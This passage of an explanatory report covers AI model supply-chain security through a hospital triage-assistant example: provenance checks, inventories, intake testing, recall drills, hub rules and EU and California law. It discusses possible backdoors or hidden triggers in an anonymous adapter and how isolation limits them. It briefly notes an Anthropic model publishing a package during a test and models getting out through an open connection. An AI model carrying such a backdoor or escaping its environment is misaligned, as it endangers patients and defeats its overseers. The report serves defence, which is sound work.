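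On 15 January the government eliminated Naver Cloud and allowed Upstage to continue. The rules permitted open-source parts, but The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) explains that teams had to train from newly initialised weights. Asia Business Daily reports that Naver Cloud would have advanced on its scores alone. Comparing the weights established where the encoder came from, but the ministry still had to decide how much borrowing was acceptable. Digital Today reports that Upstage had also used parts of an open-source program for running models and corrected the licence notice during the dispute, but shared code like this is not evidence of shared weights.

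### Cost, cooperation and dishonest authors

The methods differ in what they cost, whose help they need and how easily a dishonest author can get round them.

| Evidence | Cost | Who must cooperate | What a dishonest author can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared in an AIBOM | Some of the author's time | The author | Enter anything |
| Signature on a file | Little computing, but keys or accounts to protect | The publisher, and users who check | Sign a false statement, though only under an identity the author controls |
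| Attestation during training | A suitable platform or processor, chosen in advance | The developer, and the platform or manufacturer | Use bad data, or leave earlier steps out |
| Inferred from configuration files | Very little, even for a whole hub | Nobody, if the files are public | Edit the settings or tags |
| Inferred from weights | Downloading and comparing both models | Nobody, if both sets of weights are public | Disguise the weights, or distil the model |

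An honest author can easily provide the first two, and a signature is worth the small extra effort because it protects users from anyone who later tampers with the file. Attestation during training gives the most detailed evidence, but few outside suppliers are likely to offer it now. Comparing weights is the best option when the author is dishonest or has disappeared, as the adapter's author may have.

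Declarations and weight comparisons also work well together. If an author names the base model, an investigator has to compare only one pair of models instead of searching a hub with millions, so an author who names the wrong one risks being caught. The check doesn't discourage false claims about training data, because the independence test treats two models as unrelated even if they learned from exactly the same texts.

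## What developers and adopters can change in their own organisations

The hospital can change what its own staff do before they load a part and after a part goes wrong, but it cannot make the adapter's author sign a file or repeat the training on special hardware. The start-up is in a similar position, because it adopts one company's model and supplies another company.

Several bodies have published detailed advice. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) comes from an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) revised its guidance with cyber agencies from seven other countries, and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre also publishes the joint text, as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. American healthcare organisations produced the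 Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The advice is based mainly on expert judgement and experience with ordinary software. No study seems to have compared organisations that follow it with similar ones that don't, so the case for most of these changes depends on incidents and on evidence from other fields.

### Knowing what is in use

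The obvious response to missing metadata is an inventory of every outside part an organisation runs. On its website, the Coalition for Secure AI claims that many organisations find three to five times as many AI deployments as they had estimated. This figure is best read as practitioners' experience, but undercounting is easy to explain. The Health Sector Coordinating Council describes medical devices that gained AI through firmware updates and record systems whose AI features were activated without being assessed. A list compiled from purchase orders would miss these additions and the triage assistant, because nobody bought them separately.

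A technician could start the hospital's inventory in a day. Each entry needs the part's exact version, hash and source, and the machines it runs on. It should also mark each detail as checked by staff, stated by a supplier, or unknown. "Start-up's model, version 2" is a statement copied from the volunteer group's page, and without that label it would look like an established fact.

Inventories go out of date when people fill them in for an audit and then stop updating them. The New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved. If a hospital's computers load only files whose hashes are in the registry, an out-of-date entry stops the software and somebody has to correct it. This could happen overnight, so night staff need an emergency override that records each use.

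The best evidence for inventories comes from ordinary software. In December 2021, programmers learned of a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging library used in a vast number of programs. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding. An inventory would have shortened the search for affected programs, but not the repairs.

People who make or change models can let software write much of the record. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends documenting the tools and libraries behind each training run, and using automated workflows to track them because practitioners cannot reasonably follow every indirect dependency by hand. If the hospital's technicians merged or compressed a model themselves, a short script could save the settings and the hashes of all the files. Hugging Face provides indirect evidence that such records last. Derived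 models there nearly always keep their parents' configuration settings, which software copies automatically, but few name a training dataset, which somebody has to type in. However, a script that records which dataset a developer used does not record what is wrong with it, and the logs help only if someone reads them.

A person still has to write down a model's known weaknesses, and managers decide whether that person gets time and credit for it. Some teams in Widder and Nafus's interviews left this work to contractors. The start-up's manager could treat a model as unfinished until a colleague from another team has answered ten questions about it using only its documents. The questions could include which medical texts went into the model and which patients it rates inaccurately. This might take half a day per release. Counting completed fields would be quicker, but it would reward placeholder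 text. Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026) also calls for incentives alongside technical safeguards, though nobody seems to have tested which incentives improve the records. Specialists also leave gaps, and the approved text of the Coalition for Secure AI's supply-chain document still contains a note in capital letters to add a missing reference.

### Being able to lose a supplier

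Third-party dependence is easier to manage if an organisation knows which suppliers could do the most harm. In an afternoon, a doctor and a technician could rank the hospital's suppliers by what would happen if each one closed, and by what would happen if its product gave wrong results unnoticed. The base-model company could close without affecting patients, because the hospital has its own copy of the model. But the compressed file could keep running for months while underrating heart attacks. The anonymous author and the volunteer group therefore belong near the top, even though they are free and would come last in a ranking by spending.

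The Health Sector Coordinating Council sorts AI systems into four levels by the harm they could do, and gives AI-driven triage as an example of the second-highest. A system's ranking goes out of date when its use changes, for instance if the hospital lets patients chat with the assistant. The cyber agencies' joint guidance also prioritises suppliers with critical security functions. These suppliers are easy to overlook, as LiteLLM's users found when attackers reached the library through a security scanner.

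An internal copy protects the hospital if a supplier disappears or changes a file without notice. A technician downloads the file once, scans and tests it on an isolated machine, records its hash and puts it in an internal store. The working computers then get their files only from that store. This takes little work, and incidents from 2026 support it. One malicious LiteLLM release was available for about two hours, and the package that an Anthropic model published during a test was available for about one. An organisation that waited a week before installing ordinary updates would have avoided both. With Diffusers, a week's delay would have done little harm, because the corrected version came out three months before Zafran published the details.

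Three cases cannot establish a general rule, and a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using should not wait a week. The delay also helps only if someone else examines the update during that week. Otherwise, the attack starts a week later. Each internal copy needs a review date, because a file that nobody reviews keeps its old flaws.

An exit plan covers what the hospital will do when the copy is no longer good enough. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises customers to demand at least 12 to 18 months' notice before a supplier ends a product. If the assistant fails suddenly, the hospital plans to let nurses rate patients unaided. This plan is easy to write but much harder to keep realistic, because nurses who have relied on the assistant for a year may be slow without it. The head of emergency nursing could switch it off for one shift a month and compare waiting times. This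 suggestion rests on expert opinion, but the exercise would produce evidence about the hospital's own plan.

Contracts can give the hospital rights it would not otherwise have. The council's suggested terms include notice of security incidents within 24 to 48 hours, 30 days' warning of ordinary updates and 72 hours' warning of security patches. They would also let the customer delay or refuse an update, and would require the supplier to disclose the outside models and data it uses. A buyer and a lawyer would need time to negotiate these terms, and only the start-up and the testing firm are likely to sign.

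A notice period also starts only when the supplier learns of the problem. Irregular told OpenAI about its open internet connection two days after hearing of it from Anthropic, which would roughly meet a 48-hour limit, but the connection had been letting models out since April. In *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains*, Gözüküçük-Ugurlu argues that contracts can give a false sense of control because most checks on vendors rest on declarations and good faith. She works for a consultancy that advises on such matters, but the Irregular case fits her point. A right to audit does little if the customer never uses it, so the hospital could ask the start-up for one piece of proof a year, such as the licence for one of its medical texts.

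### Checking a part before anyone relies on it

An intake check replaces some inherited trust with evidence. Before anyone uses a component, a technician confirms which account published it, scans the files, reads the licence and looks for test results. The Coalition for Secure AI goes further and advises strict policies against deploying any model without proper provenance documentation. Taken literally, this would rule out most models on Hugging Face, and staff soon learn to get around a rule they can rarely follow. The Health Sector Coordinating Council allows conditional approval as well as approval and rejection, so a hospital can accept a component with gaps in its records but limit what it may do.

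Introducing a form does not guarantee safer work, as studies of surgical checklists show. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a 19-item safety checklist. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues reported that the rate in 101 Ontario hospitals went from 0.71% to 0.65% after they introduced checklists, a difference that could be due to chance. One explanation is that the eight hospitals trained their teams to use the list, while many in Ontario merely ticked boxes. Another is that the earlier study, which compared each hospital only with its own past, overstated the benefit.

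A manager can look for signs that staff no longer carry out an intake check properly. If staff have approved 200 parts and never restricted or refused one, they are probably not checking. The manager could also submit a file whose hash does not match the published one and see whether anyone objects.

Somebody other than the person who chose the part should approve it. The coalition recommends two-person review for the code that defines a model, a familiar practice in ordinary software. Extending it to the choice of parts seems sensible but is untested. Suppose that the chooser and the approver each overlook a serious fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both overlook it is:

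0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

If the approver is busy and signs half the forms unread, the chance rises to:

0.20 × (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.12

Two technicians who trust the same well-known name will tend to miss the same fake. An approver from another department who sees the evidence before the first technician's recommendation is more likely to notice what that technician missed.

Testing each derived model afresh is better supported than the other checks, because the fine-tuning experiments showed how much a model can change after its developer last tested it. The New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend testing every new version before approving it, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council adds that the tests should use local data.

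The number of cases matters. Fifty very urgent cases were too few to show that the triage assistant recognised 86% of such patients when the base model had managed 92%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital needs:

n ≈ [(1.645√(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.842√(0.86 × 0.14)) ÷ 0.06]² ≈ 151

Finding and rating about 150 old urgent cases might take a senior nurse a week. The test loses its value if the team keeps choosing whichever version does best on the same cases, so the team should hold some back until the final decision. The cyber agencies also warn that a comparison is invalid if someone has tampered with the reference data.

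### An intake decision for the anonymous adapter

Suppose the hospital now puts the adapter through the intake check it originally skipped. The adapter is already part of the compressed file, but its original file is still on the hub, so the technicians can examine it separately.

| Question | Answer on record | Substitute for a missing answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it? | An account name | None, though the team can send a message | The author's identity and motive |
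| Which model does it fit? | The start-up's model, with no version given | Attach it to each version and compare accuracy | The version, if the results are similar |
| What did it learn from? | A named dataset of practice notes | Read 200 notes and compare the ratings by sex and age | Which model wrote the notes |
| How did the author test it? | Nothing | Run the hospital's 150 urgent cases | Behaviour on rare cases and triggers |
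| Do the files contain code? | The format is safetensors | Confirm the format and scan the files | Very little |
| May a hospital use it? | A label reading "Apache-2.0" | Read the licences of the model and data behind it | Whether the author had the right to grant the licence |
| Who will repair it? | Nobody | Keep a copy and plan a replacement | Whether anyone would report a fault |

The hospital could accept the adapter if the author supplied the missing facts, the tests went well and a nurse would catch any mistake before it hurt a patient. It should reject the adapter if the scan finds code the hospital cannot remove, the accuracy is too low or an upstream licence forbids medical use. In this example, the tests go well and no upstream licence forbids medical use, but the author does not reply.

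Nothing suggests that the adapter has a backdoor, but no test has ruled one out, and a backdoor in a triage system could kill someone. The team therefore recommends isolation, and the head of emergency medicine approves it. The assistant runs on a computer with no internet connection, and the surrounding program discards any output except a number from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most urgent. Each nurse enters a rating before seeing the assistant's, and the hospital uses the higher of the two:

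final rating = max(nurse's rating, assistant's rating)

A hidden trigger can no longer lower a patient's urgency below the nurse's rating, but it could still raise other patients' ratings and lengthen the queue. If the department sees 120 patients a day and the assistant wrongly raises 5% of them, six people go ahead of somebody who needs a doctor more. The nurses also save no time, because they rate everyone themselves, but the hospital keeps a second opinion that may catch a patient whom a tired nurse has underrated.

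The approval expires after three months. In that time, the team tries to train its own adapter on the hospital's past cases, if it can get permission to use them. Training an adapter costs far less than training a whole model, so the part with the weakest records is one of the cheapest to replace. If the technicians then merge and compress the result themselves, the hospital no longer needs three of its seven outside parts: the anonymous author, the practice notes and the volunteer group.

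### A recall drill

The cyber agencies recommend an incident response plan for the AI supply chain, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends rehearsing AI incidents before a system goes live. A drill on the assistant as it ran before the isolation might begin with a manager reading out an invented notice that the start-up has withdrawn version 1 of its model because it underrates the seriousness of chest pain.

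Ten minutes later, a technician finds "version 2" in the inventory and reports that the hospital is safe. A colleague points out that the entry is marked as an unchecked statement from the supplier. They write to the volunteer group and get no answer, so they run the file on 40 old chest-pain cases. Suppose that version 1 underrates 30% of such patients and version 2 underrates 5%. If the team assumes it has version 1 whenever the file underrates six or more of the 40, it will miss version 1 about 0.9% of the time and mistake version 2 for version 1 about 1.4% of the time. The file underrates 11, so the team concludes that it has version 1.

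The technicians now want to switch the assistant off, but they believe only the head of emergency medicine can authorise it, and she is treating a patient. This delays them by another 50 minutes. In the afternoon they find a second copy of the file on a computer in the training room, which was not listed in the inventory.

Next, the team has to find the patients who may have been harmed. The assistant has been running for 300 days, and 5% of the 120 daily patients have chest pain. Someone installed the current file 30 days ago, but nobody recorded the date, so the team must review 1,800 records instead of 180. Saving the file's hash with every rating would prevent this problem in future.

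The drill takes five people half a day. It tests little if everyone knows the date and the scenario, so the manager should change both each time. No study seems to measure whether such drills reduce harm from faulty models, but they expose wrong assumptions with little effort. When Hugging Face was broken into, it learned that commercial models would hinder its analysis of the attack, which a drill might have revealed beforehand.

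### One owner for each part, one person for the whole

The technicians lost 50 minutes because nobody had decided who could switch the assistant off. Each part should have one named owner, who watches for warnings about it and keeps its inventory entry current. Another person should be responsible for the whole system, because faults can arise from how parts combine, as when three suppliers each accepted a small loss of accuracy. This person needs the authority to stop the system and demand new tests, and a deputy with the same powers.

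*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to find gaps in such assignments. A team draws a diagram of who does each task and who relies on the result, then examines each task with prompts such as "missing", "overloaded", "duplicated" and "misassigned". The researchers tried this on a tool they were building to predict complications of diabetes. They found that someone needed to check the software tools used to develop the AI, and that many of their proposed safeguards would add work for the doctor using the tool.

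They worry that such a doctor could become a "liability sink", someone blamed for outputs that other people's work produced. Their other example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found several failings at the company, including poor risk analysis and a deactivated braking system. Prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. So far the method is supported by these two examples and by expert and peer review, so it is unclear whether it prevents accidents.

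At the hospital, the head of emergency medicine is a better choice than the triage nurse to be answerable for the assistant, because the nurse can neither inspect the file nor order a test. The three technicians should divide the seven parts among themselves, since all seven would overload one person. Drawing up the list takes about an hour. It goes out of date when people change jobs, but comparing it with the staff directory each month would catch most of the outdated names.

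### Whether small organisations can do this

Advice of this kind often seems to be written for large organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) labelled the first version of its guidance as written for government, infrastructure and large organisations. The health sector's guide is 109 pages long, according to Health-ISAC's *HSCC Unveils 3rd-Party AI Risk & Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The guide suggests a shorter set of baseline questions for small and rural providers, and the Australian Signals Directorate lets each organisation choose its priorities. But the health guide excludes AI applications that a hospital develops internally. The triage assistant is hard to classify because the hospital's own staff set it up from parts made by outsiders.

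The following hours are rough guesses for the invented hospital.

| Change | Cause it addresses | Who does the work | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Missing metadata | A technician | 20 |
| Automatic records | Missing metadata | A technician | 16 |
| Documentation of the hospital's own changes | Missing metadata | The technician who made them | 12 |
| Supplier ranking | Third-party dependence | A doctor and a technician | 6 |
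| Internal copies | Third-party dependence | A technician | 8 |
| Exit plan and shifts without the assistant | Third-party dependence | The head of emergency nursing | 20 |
| Contract terms | Third-party dependence | A buyer and a lawyer | 15 |
| Intake checks on seven parts | Inherited trust | A technician | 21 |
| Second approval | Inherited trust | Someone from another department | 7 |
| Fresh tests | Inherited trust | Technicians and a senior nurse | 60 |
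| Recall drill | All three | Five people | 20 |

The total is 205 hours, or about 4% of the team's time if each technician works 1,600 hours a year, though other staff would do part of the work. For a developer working alone, it would be about 13%, a serious burden. The objection is therefore partly right, and someone who shares a free model as a hobby will not do all this.

However, large organisations do not necessarily do better. Prominent organisations did badly in Jewitt and colleagues' check of licence documents, and Irregular's wealthy customers missed the open connection. Small teams also have an advantage, because their members can often find out who chose a file by asking each other.

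A small organisation can most easily reduce the work by using fewer components, because each one must be recorded, checked and approved separately. It can also match the effort to the possible harm. For a program that sorts holiday photographs, a fixed copy from the maker's official account is probably enough. A hospital should not use an assistant for emergency triage if it cannot spare anyone to test the assistant and switch it off if something goes wrong.

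## What model hubs, buyers and the law can require

The hospital's plan would take about 205 hours in its first year, and at the end nobody there would know which language model wrote the practice notes. Whoever produced the notes could have typed the model's name in a minute. If 100 hospitals use the notes and each spends an hour trying to identify the model, that minute would have saved them 100 hours, or 6,000 times as much, but whoever produced the notes would not have benefited.

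The person who can easily record a part's origin is rarely the one who suffers when the record is missing, so hospitals cannot solve this by taking more care. Somebody has to change the author's incentives. When the record is missing, a model hub can refuse the upload, a buyer can refuse to pay, and a legislature can impose a fine.

### What uploaders write when nobody insists

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a model card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Having a section doesn't guarantee much. Training data came up in 32.7% of the training sections, so the share of cards that discussed it there was roughly:

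0.743 × 0.327 ≈ 0.24

Sections on environmental impact were the rarest. There were 639, and model-building software wrote 542 of them automatically. This suggests that a hub could get more records by having its tools generate them than by asking people to write them.

The data is four years old, and some cards have probably improved. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 cards from the same site. But the two studies chose their cards and counted their contents differently, so the gap between 15% and 90% does not measure progress.

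### An experiment with 42 model cards

If good cards attracted users, producers would have a selfish reason to write them and hubs would not need to insist. Liang and colleagues tested this on 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee wrote new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. It compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of similar models whose cards it left alone:

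effect = change with a new card − change without one

Downloads of the 26 models with new cards rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the models without them, so there was no sign of an effect. Downloads of the 16 models rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%, nearly all of it from the batch of 16.

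Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and should also have reduced downloads of the comparison models. The experiment justifies a larger one, but producers could not count on more users in return for their 40 minutes.

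An employee who had not made the models could also presumably include in the cards only what an outsider could find out, a limit that an increase in downloads would not reveal. For example, nobody at Hugging Face could have named the model behind the practice notes.

In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, consumers most wanted a compulsory model-card template, while producers preferred standard names and version numbers. A hub could offer both, but only the template would make producers document the information consumers lack.

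### Rules a hub could add

A model hub can set requirements for people who have no paying customers, such as the adapter's author and the volunteer group. It could refuse any model whose page does not name a training dataset and a base model. Some uploaders would type "n/a". Nearly all the descriptions that Erfan and colleagues found are already placeholder text.

Guidance on ordinary software offers a better rule. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner bodies, asks authors to mark each missing entry as either unknown or withheld. On a model hub, this would let honest volunteers say when they don't know something. Users could also see when information was being withheld and filter their searches accordingly.

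Hubs could check some of the answers. If the volunteer group names the start-up's model as a parent, the hub could compare the two models' weights, since it has both files. This would reveal if the group had named a model from an unrelated family, but not if it had named the wrong version of the right model. The hub could also require the parent file's hash, which would at least commit the group to a specific version.

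Jewitt and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face and GitHub display upstream licences beside a project's own label and warn of conflicts. Of the chains they studied in which every part had a declared licence, 37.5% lost at least one category of licence between dataset and application, and 32.0% lost one between dataset and model, both of which are on Hugging Face. Hugging Face alone could therefore flag about 85% of the affected chains (32.0 ÷ 37.5). A changed category is not always a breach, so the hub should ask the uploader for an explanation rather than block the upload.

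Model names are harder to protect. A rule against using another organisation's model name would have stopped some of the fakes of 2026, but it would also block legitimate derivatives, which Meta's Llama licence requires to use the name in some cases. A hub could instead have someone review uploads from new accounts before publishing them if they copy a verified organisation's model card, as the fake Privacy Filter did. It could also warn users when a file has changed since its last scan, which would have helped with Mir2k's chat templates.

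An uploader can escape all these rules by lying about anything the hub can't check, or by moving to a less strict site. The evidence of compliance is poor and comes mostly from optional fields. Nobody seems to have tested what happens when a large hub makes records of origin compulsory.

### What buyers can ask for

Buyers can make an AIBOM a condition of sale. The most detailed official list of what it should contain comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026). Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its Italian counterpart led the work on the list, which was published in May 2026. It has 50 elements in seven groups, from the system's data flows to its security controls.

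The hospital's records lack several of these elements. The entry for a model should describe its lineage, including any model used for fine-tuning or distillation, and give a hash of its weights. The entry for a dataset should cover its sources and, if the data is synthetic, how its creator made it. An AIBOM that met this standard should lead the hospital to the model behind the practice notes. The AIBOM's author should also sign it, but the author may not be the model's maker.

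The elements are officially the "minimum", but the working group says they are not mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for an American security think tank, argue that the list therefore cannot serve as a minimum requirement. They also find entries such as "security controls" too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They warn that if a government demanded AIBOMs before settling what one must contain, some suppliers would do too little and others would collect unnecessary data.

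The criticism is fair, since two suppliers could claim to follow the list while disclosing quite different things. But a buyer does not have to wait for an agreed standard. The hospital could ask the start-up for five items it would use: the file's hash, the parent models with their versions, the names of the training datasets, the licences, and the name of whoever signs the answers.

CISA's July 2026 guidance is firmer about what buyers should do. It covers all software, including AI, and recommends that organisations request bills of materials. Buyers may treat a bill as incomplete if the supplier withholds essential facts about a component. But the guidance creates no new legal requirements, and it leaves the extra elements that AI may need to other documents. It also lets a bill omit files that are not code. A supplier could argue that weights are not code, so a buyer of AI should ask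 for the G7 elements as well.

The clearest evidence that such lists can spread comes from ordinary software. American officials published an agreed minimum for them in 2021, and Friedman and Leiserson cite a tracker that had counted 88 related standards and regulations by June 2026. They also know of more than one major contractor that claims to already produce AIBOMs internally. These are signs of adoption, but they do not show that the lists are accurate or that anyone reads them. A supplier could also technically meet a contract with an AIBOM full of placeholders.

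People who give their work away, such as the adapter's author and the volunteer group, can ignore procurement terms. A small buyer may be unable to get a large company to accept such terms, but a health ministry buying for every hospital in the country would have more bargaining power.

### The EU AI Act at the top of the chain

The European Union's AI Act can compel the base-model company to disclose information that no single hospital could obtain. Article 53 covers providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many products. It gives them four duties:

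- keep technical documentation, including on training and testing, for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need about its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

The documentation for authorities and the documentation for other companies must both cover the type and provenance of the training data. Under the European Commission's template, the public summary should list the main data sources, any general-purpose model that the new one modifies, and any models used to generate synthetic data.

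Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to the authorities and to companies that build on the model, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the architecture and use, under a licence that does not, for example, forbid commercial use. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

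These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There is little evidence yet of how well companies comply. Longpre and colleagues' record of declining disclosure ends in August 2025, the month the duties began.

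### When modifying a model makes someone its provider

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission proposes that this happens when:

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

The new provider's duties then cover only the modification, including any new training data.

The rule could apply to Composer 2. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much computing as training the Kimi base did, or about nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU and the model counts as general-purpose, Cursor would have to publish a summary, and the template calls for naming Kimi in it. Cursor's announcement left Kimi out, but that does not prove a breach, because the Act does not require the name to appear there.

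The start-up falls far below the threshold. The computing needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the large company used 15 trillion tokens and the start-up used one billion, the start-up's share is 1/15,000, and it would have to train on five trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold. The threshold spares small companies a burden, but it also means the start-up would not have to list its medical texts under Article 53. The adapter's author and the volunteer group would be exempt for the same reason.

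Much of the risk can enter in the middle of the supply chain. Reed and colleagues note that companies that customise models are often smaller and less technically capable than the original developers, yet they adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs.

### Article 25 and the hospital

The AI Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Under Article 25, anyone who puts their name on a high-risk system already in use, substantially modifies it, or changes another AI system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes the provider. A hospital would therefore become a provider if it used an ordinary chatbot to triage emergency patients from its nurses' notes. If the invented hospital were in the EU, it would probably be a provider even without Article 25, because it assembled the assistant itself and put it into service.

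It would then need technical documentation that describes the training datasets and their provenance. The duty would fall on the organisation that knows least about them, much as Cobbe and colleagues feared when they criticised the draft. The final text helps somewhat by requiring a company to cooperate and hand over the necessary information if someone else turns its AI system to a high-risk use. But the company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may do so, and a single sentence in its terms of use may be enough.

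Article 25 also requires the provider and its suppliers of components and services to agree in writing what information and help the suppliers will give. This could force the start-up to disclose its medical texts. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The practice notes and the loading library would be exempt if their licences qualify, and the adapter probably would be too. It is less clear whether the start-up's version counts as a general-purpose model in its own right.

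None of this is binding yet, because an amending law postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, which were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. The later date may apply to some triage software sold as a medical device.

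Once the rules apply, they could work mainly by making undocumented parts unusable. A hospital that cannot describe the adapter's training data could not lawfully rely on it, and would switch to a supplier with good records. A hospital in a hurry might instead write a vague description and hope that nobody checks.

Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. The BSI has published technical requirements for these bills of materials. The Act could improve records of ordinary code, such as loading libraries, but it does not require a list of training data.

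### California's disclosure law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 covers more of the developers in the middle of the supply chain. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems for the public to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must identify the sources or owners of the datasets and state whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law applies to systems released since 2022, whether free or paid.

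Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, and the law has no one-third threshold. If the start-up offered a medical chatbot to Californians, it would probably have to describe its medical texts. The law would not cover the hospital's assistant, because patients do not use it and the law's definition of the public excludes a hospital's medical staff. It is doubtful whether a bare model file on a hub counts as a "system or service".

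The law exempts some security, aviation and national defence systems, but developers can probably avoid detailed disclosure more easily by relying on its vague wording. A developer can describe its sources as "publicly available websites" and claim to have given a high-level summary. The law does not require anyone to verify the summary, so readers cannot tell from a posted page whether it is complete. The law also sets no penalty of its own.

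### Which gaps would close

| Missing record | Hub rules | Buyers' terms | EU and California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's training data | Dataset field, which the company could mark "withheld" | Unlikely for one hospital | EU public summary, and a Californian one if the system is for the public |
| Start-up's medical texts | Dataset field | Yes, if the start-up agrees | Possibly a written agreement under Article 25 |
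| Adapter author's identity | Yes, if the hub verifies accounts | No | No |
| Versions in the compressed file | Parent hashes | No | No |
| Model that wrote the practice notes | A field for synthetic datasets | No | No |
| File the testing firm examined | No | Yes, by asking for its hash | Possibly a written agreement under Article 25 |

The hospital's three weakest records are those for the adapter, the volunteer group and the practice notes. Only the model hub could fill them in, even if laws were strict and buyers careful. Law is the best way to get the base-model company's data, and a contract is the best way to get the testing firm's.

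### Volunteers, secrets and false entries

Many people share models as a hobby, and some would stop if a hub required an hour of paperwork. Documenting all 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face at 40 minutes per model card would take nearly two million hours. Documenting only the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads would take about 65,000 hours, or roughly 41 years of full-time work, spread over thousands of people. A hub could ask every uploader for two or three fields and require the rest only once a model becomes popular. This is a reasonable compromise, but the uploader may be unreachable by that point, in which case the hub could display a warning that nobody has documented the model.

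In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 60% of producers also thought that making the SPDX format for bills of materials compulsory would meet resistance, compared with 34.7% of consumers. One producer compared tracing every data source and library to counting grains of sand on a beach. This is another reason to let software do much of the recording.

Companies have a stronger trade-secret objection to disclosure than volunteers do. In December 2025, the AI company xAI sued California over Assembly Bill 2013, arguing among other things that it would have to give away valuable information about its data. The objection has some force against publishing an exact list of sources, which competitors could copy, but much less against telling a regulator in confidence or telling a hospital whether the data included patients' records. The AI Act already sets different disclosures for the public,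 customers and authorities, and protects trade secrets in each case. As a result, outsiders cannot check the most detailed records.

Requiring records may also lead to more false ones, since some people will invent an answer to get past a form. An "unknown" option gives honest uploaders much less reason to do so. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for answering its requests with incorrect information. Anonymous uploaders have little to fear from such fines, so the hub should first require records that it can check against the files. These checks would usually miss a false dataset name.

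### Power for the dominant hub

Stricter rules would give Hugging Face more influence over which models people use, because it would decide which accounts to verify, which warnings to display and when an explanation is good enough. Nvidia's purchase of the hub makes that influence more sensitive. A mistake in a rule or a scanner would also affect nearly everyone at once.

This justifies limiting how the hub uses its power, but it is a weak reason to leave the fields optional. The hub already decides how its search results and trending list work, and in 2026 malware reached the top of that list. The hub could publish its rules, apply them to Nvidia's own models, give reasons when it blocks an upload and let an outside body hear appeals. Uploaders should also be able to export their records in an open format such as SPDX or CycloneDX. If they sign the records with their own keys, the signatures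 will remain valid on other sites.
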